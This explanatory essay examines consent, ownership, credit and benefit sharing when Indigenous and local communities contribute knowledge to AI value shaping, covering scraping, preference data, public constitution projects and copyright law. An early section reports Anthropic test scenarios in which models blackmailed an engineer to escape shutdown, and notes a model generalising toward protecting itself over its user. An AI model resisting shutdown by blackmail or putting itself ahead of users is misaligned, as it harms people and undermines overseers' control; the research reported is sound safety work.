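# Consent, ownership and benefit sharing when communities contribute knowledge to shape AI values

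## What does it mean for a community to contribute to an AI system's values?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. People use these models, through products like ChatGPT and Claude, to get answers and advice and to carry out tasks. Every model has habits, such as refusing some requests, taking a certain tone and giving some considerations more weight than others. These habits come from text that people wrote, judgements they made and principles they set down. The companies that train the models choose this material, and some of it belongs, in one sense or another, to particular peoples and communities.

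Value shaping is the part of AI development that determines how a model behaves and what it treats as right, as distinct from its factual knowledge. A community contributes to a model's values when its material enters that process. It may contribute on purpose, by recording its teachings for a developer, or unknowingly, when a developer's software copies an anthropologist's old transcripts from a library website. Whether either kind of contribution is legitimate depends on permission, property, credit and money. Indigenous organisations, companies and governments have fought for decades over the same issues with plants, medicines and archives.

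### How a model gets its behaviour

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of "Once upon a", which is likely to be followed by "time". A model that can predict how a sermon, a court judgment or a family quarrel will continue has also learned a good deal about what people approve of and condemn. But it has learned all of these attitudes together, and it will continue a cruel text as readily as a kind one.

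At this step a community could give recorded stories and teachings, transcribed and perhaps translated. Many communities have already done so without knowing it. *AI Reflections*, a teaching resource from the University of British Columbia, recounts how researchers, governments and churches collected data on Indigenous peoples without consent. Much of that data was later printed and then put online, where the bots that gather training text are likely to find anything public.

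Evidence from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suggests that stories can change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied staged dilemmas in which a model could do things such as blackmail an engineer to escape a shutdown. They trained a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Bad behaviour also fell in a trial that used only stories, none of them specifically about blackmail. An AI wrote those stories to order, so the result does not carry over directly to a people's own narratives about rivers and kin.

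Next comes training on preference data, which are records of people judging which of two or more model answers is better. In the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to give each answer a score, r, in such a way that the scores reproduce the judgements. The usual assumption is that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal and about 88% if A leads by two points. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The scoring model does not keep individual judgements separate, and it also grades answers to questions that no judge saw.

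A community could contribute its members' judgements of an AI system's answers. Suppose a user asks how to catch as many fish as possible before the season closes. Two answers list the same nets and baits, but one adds that the first fish of the run should be left to pass. A judge from a distant city may find that addition preachy, while a judge who lives off the river may find it irresponsible to leave it out. The choice of judges matters because a scoring model can be a poor guide in situations its training has not prepared it for. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's scoring model to select training examples for their dilemmas, it did worse than a plain filter for good conduct. They believe it had a poor sense of what was appropriate in that setting.

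In the third step the developer trains the model against a value specification, a written statement of how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the text to produce training material: documents that teach the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, answers that accord with it, and rankings of possible answers. A written principle can therefore lead to thousands of machine-made texts and judgements, and the training steps overlap.

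A model does not always follow what its developer has written. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target that the company trains its models towards and tests them against. Training can lag behind the text and cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

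At this step, a community could contribute written principles. These would be its most compact contribution and probably the easiest to identify afterwards, but also the most exposed to other people's editing. At OpenAI, for example, dozens of employees have written parts of the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff approves the final changes.

It also matters whether a community gives the reasons for its principles. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined a temptation, and misconduct in the tests fell from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning well about its ethics, misconduct fell to about 3%. If this holds more widely, a model will learn less from a rule about fish alone than from the rule and the teaching behind it. A community that wants a model to learn its values properly would then have a reason to share more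 of the knowledge it may most want to protect.

### The river-fishing case

An invented example gives these contributions a size. Neither the people nor the developer exists.

A people of 8,000, with members in two countries, lives by fishing along a river and has a council of elders. The community gives an AI developer 40 recorded testimonies, 12 written principles and 5,000 preference judgements made by 60 of its members. The developer uses one million judgements in total. Its yearly revenue is 10 billion dollars and its profit is 2 billion.

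The people's judgements make up 0.5% of the developer's total, but this figure counts records and does not measure influence. The testimonies and principles have no comparable figure, since nobody can readily say what share of a model's conduct comes from 12 sentences. The 60 judges are fewer than one in a hundred of the people whose outlook their choices represent. It is also unclear from the facts whether the council can speak for members on both sides of the border.

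### Whose knowledge it is

Much of the testimonies' content would be traditional knowledge, meaning knowledge, practices and expressions that a community develops, passes on and often holds collectively under its own rules. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) distinguishes a narrow sense, which covers know-how, skills, practices and innovations, from a general sense that also includes cultural expressions such as signs and symbols. The general sense suits value shaping better, because a story about why the first fish must pass is both know-how and expression. Governments have not agreed on any definition. Traditional knowledge also does not have to be old. *Traditional knowledge*, by the ICCA Consortium, an association concerned with territories that Indigenous peoples and communities conserve, uses "traditional" to refer to how people acquire and use the knowledge, and includes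 constant adaptation among its recognised features. A fishing rule that the elders revised ten years ago, after the water warmed, would still qualify.

No single definition of Indigenous peoples binds all governments either. The most widely used legal test comes from Convention 169, a 1989 treaty of the International Labour Organization. It applies to peoples who descend from the populations of a country or region at the time of conquest, colonisation or the drawing of the present borders, and who keep some or all of their own social, economic, cultural and political institutions. A people's own identification as Indigenous is a fundamental criterion. The river people would meet this test if its ancestors fished there before the border existed, its institutions survive and it regards itself as Indigenous. Its two governments might disagree about whether it does.

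"Local communities" is a looser term, which the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity uses but does not define. In practice it covers fishing villages, herders, small farmers and forest dwellers who share a place, a way of living from it and customs about its use, whether or not they claim descent from a people older than the state. WIPO's *Glossary* also records no universally accepted definition of "beneficiaries", the people whom protection should serve. In everyday speech a congregation or a trade union is a community too, and could just as well contribute values. Indigenous peoples are in a stronger position than any of these groups because international instruments recognise them as holders of collective rights over their culture.

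The main one of these instruments is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Three of its articles are relevant to the river people's gift.

Under Article 11 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, Indigenous peoples have the right to practise and revitalise their cultural traditions and customs. States must provide redress, which may include restitution, for cultural, intellectual, religious or spiritual property taken without a people's free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) or in violation of its laws and customs. FPIC means that a people agrees through its own institutions, without pressure, before the activity starts and with full information.

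Under Article 19 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, through the peoples' own representative institutions, to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them.

The most relevant part of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is Article 31. Under it, Indigenous peoples have the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions, including oral traditions, and their intellectual property over all of these. States must take effective measures, together with Indigenous peoples, to recognise and protect the exercise of these rights.

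The Declaration is not a treaty, and a people cannot sue on it alone, though legislatures can write it into law, as Canada and British Columbia have done. Its duties fall on states. Citing Article 19 against an AI company stretches the article, since a contract between a developer and a council of elders is neither a law nor an administrative measure. Article 31, on cultural heritage, fits better. It plainly covers a recorded teaching, which is oral tradition, but it is much less clear that a member's choice of one chatbot answer over another counts as heritage, even if a lifetime of such teachings informs the choice.

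### Why values are unlike other data

The Heiltsuk Nation, on the coast of British Columbia, already combines traditional knowledge with AI. According to UBC, the Nation and its partners run a system called SalmonVision, which counts salmon from images as the fish swim through weirs based on traditional designs. The counts help the Nation decide how many fish it can take. William Housty, of its resource management department, considers this ethical because the technology informs decisions that people make. Using a community's knowledge to shape an AI system's values is different because it moves part of the decision-making into the model.

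Values, like other information, are not used up when they are shared, and they often work better when more people hold them. For example, a river community's rule of letting the first fish pass protects the run better when more fishers follow it. If a developer trains an AI system on that rule without asking, the community still has it. The community's complaint must therefore rest on something other than loss, such as distortion, disrespect, a breach of its own rules about who may tell what, or an outsider profiting from the rule.

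Many peoples may also hold the same value. If three other river peoples let the first fish pass, a refusal by the council of elders will not keep the rule out of the model, and the council's agreement cannot count as consent from the other three peoples. Personal records and household surveys seldom raise this problem because they are about particular people.

Communities also contribute context, without which the meaning of a value can change. UBC reports that the Cherokee Nation grounded a task force report on AI in its community values, one of which reads, in English, "Be stingy with one another's existence, like a mother with child." The task force drew from this saying a duty to protect citizens' data as it would protect their existence. But stinginess is a vice in ordinary English, so a model trained on the English line alone might learn something closer to grudgingness. The first-fish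 rule also depends on context. Without the river and its spawning run, it could become advice for fishing in a stocked pond, where following it protects nothing.

A value trained into a model affects every user because it can show up in any conversation, whereas an error in a tide table misleads only people who ask about tides. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's specification, warns that a model's errors can compound or repeat across conversations, and that narrow training often has broad effects. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even where this does the person no good, might generalise and put protecting itself ahead of the person it is talking to. Similarly, a principle about fish could become a general deference to custom. Users who have never heard of the river would live with the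 result, and they did not agree to it either. This gives them a stake in the bargain that outsiders to an ordinary sale of data lack.

### Four claims

Calls for fairness to contributing communities usually treat four separate claims as one. Consent is the power to accept or refuse a use before it begins. Ownership is a lasting right to control a thing, keep others from using it and license it on chosen terms. Credit is being named as the source. Benefit is a share of what the use yields, in money or otherwise.

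Consent, ownership, benefit and credit can each exist without the others. A person who gives an interview consents to the recording but often does not own it. In many countries, broadcasters can legally play recorded music without permission if they pay, so musicians benefit without having consented. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and colleagues thank 16 outside commenters by name, but the commenters do not own the text, which Anthropic lets anyone use for any purpose without permission. A firm with a trade secret has the control that comes with ownership and needs no public credit.

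Members of the river people could reasonably want different things. The council might insist on consent but refuse credit, for fear that publicity would bring anglers to the river. The 60 judges might want pay for their hours but not ownership of the 5,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. An elder might want her name on her testimony and no money. The Declaration would help them unevenly, since Articles 11, 19 and 31 support consent and control but contain no express right to be named or to receive a percentage of a developer's profit.

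Someone who opposes collective ownership because they think a rule about fish is an idea, and that ideas are free to all, can still hold that the developer should ask before it records the elders and should pay the people who did the judging. If advocates of ownership won the argument, they would still have to find out who, among 8,000 people in two countries, could license the 40 testimonies.

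## On what terms do AI developers gather values and knowledge now?

Developers take most of the material that shapes a model without asking anyone. Since 2023, they and some university researchers have also asked people questions directly, through public surveys, paid judging sessions and meetings with religious scholars. These projects are small compared with the amount of copied text. Their organisers recruited or invited people individually, and none reports seeking a community's agreement through its own institutions.

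### Scraping, the default

Scraping means copying web pages automatically and in bulk. Spotted Elk, writing for the Indigenous news outlet ICT, notes that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini typically use scraped material without shared agreement or approval. *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them*, published in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, argues that this harvesting is central to how developers build AI and that it violates free, prior and informed consent. The violation follows from the definition of such consent, whatever a court would say about copyright, because agreement has to come first and the copying process does not identify whose teaching a page holds.

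Conditions that a community attaches to its material tend to get lost as the material is copied and reused. Even the datasets that developers use to teach models how to behave have poor provenance records, which should show where data came from, who gave it and on what conditions. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 of these datasets. On the popular sites where developers download them, more than 70% of licences were "unspecified". On Hugging Face, one of these sites, 66% of the licences checked were in a different use category from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one. A later audit of nearly 4,000 public datasets, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), found that fewer than 33% had restrictive licences, although over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets is restricted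 to non-commercial use.

Suppose the river people had deposited their testimonies years ago in a university archive that allowed only non-commercial use. A researcher could have included the transcripts in a larger collection, someone else could have uploaded that collection again with no licence, and a developer could then have trained on it in good faith. Some of these lost terms can be recovered. Mahari and colleagues cut the share of unspecified licences from 72% to 30% by tracing datasets back to the terms their creators had set. But even an accurate licence gives only the terms of whoever compiled the dataset, who may never have asked the people whose words are in it.

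It is hard to establish how much Indigenous material is in training data. A widely circulated figure of 1,800 datasets with Indigenous cultural content is unreliable. Inter Press Service's *International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples 2025* (2025) attributes it to researchers in 2023 but names no study. Its most likely source is a 2023 audit by Mahari and colleagues, which covered "1800+" text datasets. If so, someone mistook the total number of datasets audited for the number with Indigenous content. The audit recorded each dataset's languages, tasks, topics, sources, creators and licences, but not whether it contained Indigenous cultural content or whether a people had consented to its use.

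Music offers better evidence, though on a smaller scale. In June 2026 *The Atlantic* added millions of tracks to AI Watchdog, its searchable record of works in datasets linked to AI development, according to Homegrown's *The Atlantic's AI Watchdog Database Is A Wakeup Call For Indian Creators*. The same month, Waatea News' *AI Music Scraping Sparks Fears for Indigenous Cultural Rights* (2026) reported that training datasets appear to include works by Māori artists such as Stan Walker, Maisey Rika and Horomona Horo, who plays traditional Māori instruments. Leah Flanagan of APRA AMCOS, a music rights organisation, said Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander artists had given no permission, according to The Music. She said many of the recordings carry language and cultural knowledge, and that cultural protocols govern them as well as copyright. Some had never been available for commercial use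 on any terms.

Songs can be searched for by performer, but a search for an elder's name would miss a story that an anthropologist published under his own name. The music finds therefore show that scraping reaches protected material, but not how much of it. In RNZ's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, Michael Running Wolf, founder of the non-profit Indigenous in AI, describes a "huge commercial incentive" to gather Indigenous language data for voice systems and language models.

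Communities do not gain much influence in exchange. The 2024 audit found more languages in public datasets than before, but no significant improvement since 2013 in how evenly the data covers languages and regions. Developers can train a model on a small people's stories without permission, and those stories can still have almost no influence on the model because the data contains so much more English text.

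### Asking the public for rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited a sample representative of the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not do the same for race. The researchers kept only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had produced a lot of off-topic text. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on proposed rules, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

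The organisers then worked the statements over. The Collective Intelligence Project removed those it judged duplicate, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. Software sorted the voters into two groups by their pattern of votes, and each statement received a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

The researchers kept statements scoring above about 0.723, a cut-off they chose so that the public constitution would contain 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, so it would be excluded. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as training instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public constitution ended up with 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58, according to Tech Newsday's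 *Anthropic seeks public help to govern AI models* (2023). About half the ideas overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

Multiplying the shares protects a minority only if it is large and distinct enough for the software to find, so it does nothing for a very small community. The 8,000 river fishers would probably not have had a single member in a sample of 1,002 Americans, and when most voters have no opinion on a principle, they pass on it and it drops out. Two of the statements that failed for lack of consensus bear directly on collective claims. One ranked the common good above individual preferences, and the other ranked individual liberty above collective welfare.

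The instructions gave participants reason to expect a large effect. They described the rules as ones "we will use to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and promised voters a part in decision-making at a leading AI lab. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports a more modest outcome. The company trained two small research models, one on the public's constitution and one on the version its employees had curated, while Claude itself still relied on the employees' version at that time. The research model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions tested and did equally well at language and mathematics.

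OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's preferences with the Model Spec, a document already in use. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States and all able to read English, reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts each. For every prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. A separate AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, which the participants did not review themselves, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

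The 80% agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had earlier trained on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec. Its rankings may therefore have matched people's partly because of that training, regardless of the Spec's wording.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, some drafted by a researcher and some by an automated process. Through an internal review, it adopted some, deferred others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Public input also has the least influence on the rules with the most authority, because changes become less likely the higher a rule stands in the Spec's hierarchy.

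### Paying people to judge answers

Researchers at the University of Oxford led the project with the clearest terms, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Over a month in late 2023, the team paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models and score their answers. An ethics board approved the data collection. Each participant filled in a survey, wrote a short description of their values and held up to six conversations. Two were to be about something that represented their values, and two about something that people in their community, culture or country would dispute. The researchers obtained informed consent, told participants that they planned to release the data and gave them options to withdraw it. Anyone may now use the 8,011 conversations, including to develop AI systems, within the terms of the licence.

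Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £10.50 each. That is roughly 58 pence for each of the 27,172 rounds in which a participant scored a set of answers. At this rate, a developer would pay about £2,900 for the river people's 5,000 judgements, or £48 to each of the 60 judges. This would compensate them for their time, but not for the lifetime of fishing that makes their judgements valuable.

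Even in a project designed to bring out cultural difference, Indigenous views can be lost in the analysis. Kirk and colleagues merged small groups to get usable statistics, and their category "Other" included both people who identify as Indigenous or First Peoples and people who identify as Middle Eastern or Arab. They concede that such a category has limited or flawed real-world meaning. The data still contain the participants' own descriptions, so anyone can separate the groups again.

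Meta's researchers built a much larger collection, Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). It contains 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Despite the name, participants were sampled as individuals, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, and not as members of particular communities. The paper also identifies a weakness in all preference data that matters a great deal to communities.

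In a separate survey, the polling company YouGov asked 15,000 people in the same five countries to choose between answers to everyday questions. Some answers leaned secular and some traditional; some stressed self-expression and others economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely in every country. Zhang and colleagues put the same questions to 21 language models. The models' answers in English leaned almost entirely secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of human preferences. In 60 to 80% of cases, none of a model's four answers leaned traditional, or none leaned towards security.

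People who judge a model's answers can only choose among the answers they are shown. If all four answers to a question about fishing list only nets and baits, a judge who lives off the river cannot express the view that the first fish should be allowed to pass. Zhang and colleagues found a partial remedy, which they used for the Community Alignment dataset. They asked one model to write four answers together that represent diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one security-minded answer rose from 30% to 53%. But the model can only supply values present in its training, and what it learned about river peoples may have been scraped. A community that wrote some of the candidate answers would have more influence than one that only picked among them.

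### Inviting religious thinkers

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions in 2026 with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, reports more than a dozen meetings. About 15 Christian thinkers met with Anthropic in late March, and a meeting in late April included participants from Judaism, Hinduism, Sikhism, Mormonism and the Greek Orthodox Church.

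Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes how two of the guests were invited. Greg Cootsona, who directs an organisation called AI and Faith, received an e-mail. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, came through a friend of a friend after Anthropic had asked for names. No church chose either of them as its delegate. Anthropic does not name the groups, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included any Indigenous peoples, and none of the traditions that Scientific American lists is Indigenous. The exclusion of Indigenous peoples is a familiar complaint about AI. In September, the United Nations (2026) published an article asking how inclusive AI can be when Indigenous peoples have no say in AI policies.

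Anthropic hopes that the conversations "might inform" Claude's constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviours it tests. In one of them, scholars of neuroscience and character formation kept returning to the role of a mentor as an external conscience, someone to turn to under pressure. This has already led to an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a tool it could call in the middle of a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude used the tool just before consequential actions, and when the researchers built it into Claude's decision process, rates of misconduct fell markedly on several internal tests. They have not yet separated the effect of the reminder from the effect of pausing.

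This contribution is unusually easy to trace, because an idea from one meeting became a tool that changed what a model did. Yet Anthropic's account does not name the scholars. They may have preferred not to be named, but the company has named outsiders before, in its constitution.

### The terms side by side

The same six questions apply to every project, and to scraping.

| | Scraping | Public constitution: Huang and colleagues | PRISM: Kirk and colleagues | Collective alignment: OpenAI | Religious dialogues: Anthropic |
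|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was asked? | Nobody | 1,002 US adults, as individuals | 1,500 online workers, as individuals | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, as individuals | Invited scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 groups |
| What were they told? | Nothing | That their votes would instruct the company's chatbot | Consent form, including plans to release the data | Not stated | Not stated |
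| Paid? | No | Not stated | £9 an hour | Not stated | Not stated |
| Credited? | Not as a rule | No; the researchers collected no names | Under a pseudonymous ID | In aggregate statistics only | Not by name |
| Can they withdraw? | They never agreed | Not stated | Yes, options to withdraw data | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who decided? | The developer | The researchers and Anthropic | Whoever trains on the data | OpenAI's internal review | Anthropic |

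A term marked "not stated" may still have applied. Survey companies usually pay participants, and a guest at a company's headquarters may well have received travel costs and a fee. But a community preparing for talks could not learn the usual terms from what AI developers have published.

Huang et al. thank colleagues by name, and also thank the survey company's staff and the paid raters who later compared the finished models, but they don't acknowledge the 1,002 people who wrote and voted on the rules. The researchers reasonably chose not to collect names, to protect participants' privacy. That choice would also make it hard for participants to ask later for their statements to be removed, because only a random number connects each person to the record.

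### Why companies ask individuals and invited experts

Anthropic said it ran the 2023 poll because it was uncomfortable with its own power. Its employees had written Claude's principles, and the company wanted to see what people outside it would write. It considered recruiting through advertisements, its own networks or groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, but chose a national sample as a "reasonable and manageable first step". OpenAI similarly starts from the premise that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone.

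Polling individuals also means the organisers don't have to decide who represents whom, because each person has one vote and speaks only for themselves. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down their results by demographic group, partly because they did not want to claim that their input "spoke for" any particular group. Avoiding questions of representation is a real advantage when it is so uncertain whether the council of elders can speak for river people on both sides of a border.

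Anthropic turned to experts because it wanted accumulated thinking about how good character forms, which a person voting on 40 short rules is unlikely to supply. It insists that it is not aligning Claude with any one tradition's worldview and wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political views with equal depth. Green's blunter explanation is that the company's power was outstripping its "in-house wisdom".

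These are good reasons for asking individuals what they think, but they do not cover cases where a person passes on something that belongs to others. A member of the river people could have joined the 2023 poll and submitted a teaching that her elders share only within the community. The moderators checked for duplicates and abuse, but no step in the procedure would have caught this, and the organisers published the participants' statements. PRISM went further by inviting people to talk about religion, family and culture, and each participant signed a consent form only for themselves.

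### The charge of ethics-washing

Ethics-washing means borrowing the moral standing of the people one consults without changing one's behaviour. Green, who was present, rejects this charge against Anthropic. He says the company seemed sincere and that religious thinkers would quickly have spotted a pretence. The Cosmos Institute reports a similar impression from Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame. As recently as the year before, she says, she did not associate the company with an interest in religious ethics, but its questions struck her as genuine.

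Both attended the meetings by invitation, and there is no strong reason to doubt their first-hand accounts of the mood. But Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, told Scientific American that it may make more sense to judge what companies do, and their business incentives, than to work out whether they mean what they say. By that test, the terms of the meetings matter more than their tone. Anthropic says it will test what it has heard against its research and share what it learns, but it has not committed to adopting any advice, responding to it or reporting what it rejected. Green recalls people in his session wondering what to do with the information now that they had it.

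OpenAI did not commit itself any more firmly, but it documented its process better. It published the participants' rankings and distinguished between changes it adopted, deferred and set aside, so outsiders can at least check its work.

Developers have an argument for making the final decision themselves. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that can't be seen in a single answer, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. Participants had judged each answer separately and had not weighed one principle against another. Advice from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups is also bound to conflict in places. These reasons justify declining some of the advice, but not staying silent about having done so.

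Kirk and colleagues raise a version of the charge against themselves, which they call "participation-washing". They describe PRISM as participation in the sense of work, fairly paid and attributed, but admit that it is "thin" as participation in the sense of justice. They cannot give participants the power to change how any deployed model behaves, and nothing guarantees the workers a share of the profits their feedback helps to produce. A developer could tell a community this at no cost before recording starts, so that the community would know it was being offered paid work.

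The Cosmos Institute has a different complaint about the religious dialogues. It says Anthropic asked the wrong question, focusing on what Claude should become and not asking as seriously what Claude's users should remain able to do for themselves, though the traditions it invited have long experience in forming people. Whoever convenes a consultation chooses its subject. In the other projects, OpenAI selected the prompts, and Anthropic and its partner wrote the first 21 statements for their voters. The council of elders might want to begin by asking whether a chatbot should advise anyone about the river at all. In the 2023 poll, one voter proposed that "AI should not give advice", but too few others agreed for the statement to pass.

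## Can traditional knowledge or a community's values be owned?

When developers polled the public or invited clergy to talks, nobody had to decide who owned the answers. But a community that wants to refuse or charge a developer needs a right that holds even against companies it has no agreement with. A lawyer would look first to copyright, which lets the author of a work stop others from copying it. Legislators designed copyright for books, songs and maps, and it covers the river people's 40 testimonies badly and their 12 principles hardly at all.

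### Where copyright fails

Copyright requires an identifiable author. An elder who retells a story passed down to her is the author only of what she adds, such as her wording, and the community is not an author. In *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998), an Australian case about fabric that copied a painting of a sacred waterhole, the Ganalbingu people asked the Federal Court to treat them as owners of the copyright alongside the painter. The judge refused, but he held that the painter owed his people a duty to protect the ritual knowledge in the picture, and that they could go to court if he failed to act against a copyist.

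Many countries, including the United States, protect a work only once someone has written it down or recorded it, so a story that has only been told aloud has no copyright there. The person who records it may acquire rights too. In *Walter v Lane* (1900), Britain's House of Lords gave *The Times* copyright in its reporters' word-for-word accounts of speeches by Lord Rosebery, a former prime minister. Under current British law, a speaker owns the copyright in her recorded words, and whoever arranged the recording owns the copyright in the recording. But her heirs can do little with her copyright if the collector's notes don't name her.

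Copyright also expires, in Europe and the United States generally 70 years after the author's death. If an elder dies in 2036, her descendants hold the copyright until the end of 2106. After that, anyone may use the text however they like, even if her people intend to keep the teaching indefinitely. Copyright has already expired on most stories collected in the nineteenth century.

For values, the worst gap is that copyright protects expression and not ideas. The American statute lists "principle" among the things copyright cannot cover. A developer may therefore reword the 12 principles and train a model on the result. Such rewording is routine, and was done to the statements collected for the 2023 public constitution. Copyright does not protect the 5,000 preference judgements either, because a choice between answer A and answer B contains no authored expression. The European Union's separate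 database right goes to whoever invests in assembling the data, most likely the developer.

The law of breach of confidence can protect secret knowledge, and it requires no author and has no fixed term. In *Foster v Mountford* (1976), Pitjantjatjara men used it to persuade a court in Australia's Northern Territory to stop the sale there of a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford, to whom elders had revealed restricted religious knowledge in 1940. It could also help an elder whose testimony was restricted from the start, but it does not protect a teaching that is already public, or a principle that the community wants a chatbot to pass on to strangers.

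### AI training in the courts

Even if a testimony has copyright, American courts have not settled whether a developer can lawfully copy it, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The answer depends on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

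In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* the judge held that training on books was fair use but considered the company's library of pirated copies separately. Anthropic later settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta* the authors lost because they had not shown enough harm to the market for their books, and the judge warned that such copying would often be illegal. Each decision depends on the facts before the court, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes.

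Copyright payments go to rights holders, who may not be the people whose knowledge a book records. The Anthropic settlement offered about $3,000 a book, and only for books with a standard publishing number and a timely registration at the US Copyright Office. A volume of river stories that an anthropologist published in 1975 could have qualified, but the money would have gone to him, his heirs or his publisher, because the storytellers had registered nothing.

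On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit issued the first American appellate ruling on AI training and fair use, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. Ross Intelligence, a now-closed startup, had built a legal search tool with material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that its editors attach to court judgments. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. The Third Circuit upheld the district court's rulings that headnotes can be copyrighted and that Ross's use was not fair use. The appeal judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but lawyers expect to test the reasoning on generative models almost immediately.

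The ruling matters to oral tradition because a headnote restates law that judges made and nobody owns, yet its copyright belongs to the company whose editors wrote it. An outsider who summarises a people's oral law is in much the same position. The council could benefit too, since its 12 principles are about as short as headnotes and their exact wording might now count as protected. A developer that used only the ideas, and not their wording, would be safe, but light editing would not necessarily be enough. Ross's contractors had turned the headnotes into questions, and the trial judge still found infringement where a question stayed close to the original.

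Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes protection for such short texts, arguing that the court misapplied merger, the rule that wording is not protected when an idea can be put in only a few ways. "Let the first fish pass" is a fair example of such an idea.

The bigger question is now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is overseeing about a dozen combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

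European law sets more of the rules in advance. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (Kochetkov, 2025) describes two exceptions for text and data mining in the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive. Article 3 lets research organisations copy works to mine them for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content.

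An opt-out helps only the rights holder. If the river people's stories sit in a folklorist's book, only his publisher can reserve the rights to them, not the council, and nobody can once the copyright has expired. The same limit applies under American fair use, because only a copyright owner can sue. Even if Judge Stein ruled against OpenAI on every point, a people whose traditions reached the web through an outsider's notes would still have no claim.

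### Laws written for traditional knowledge

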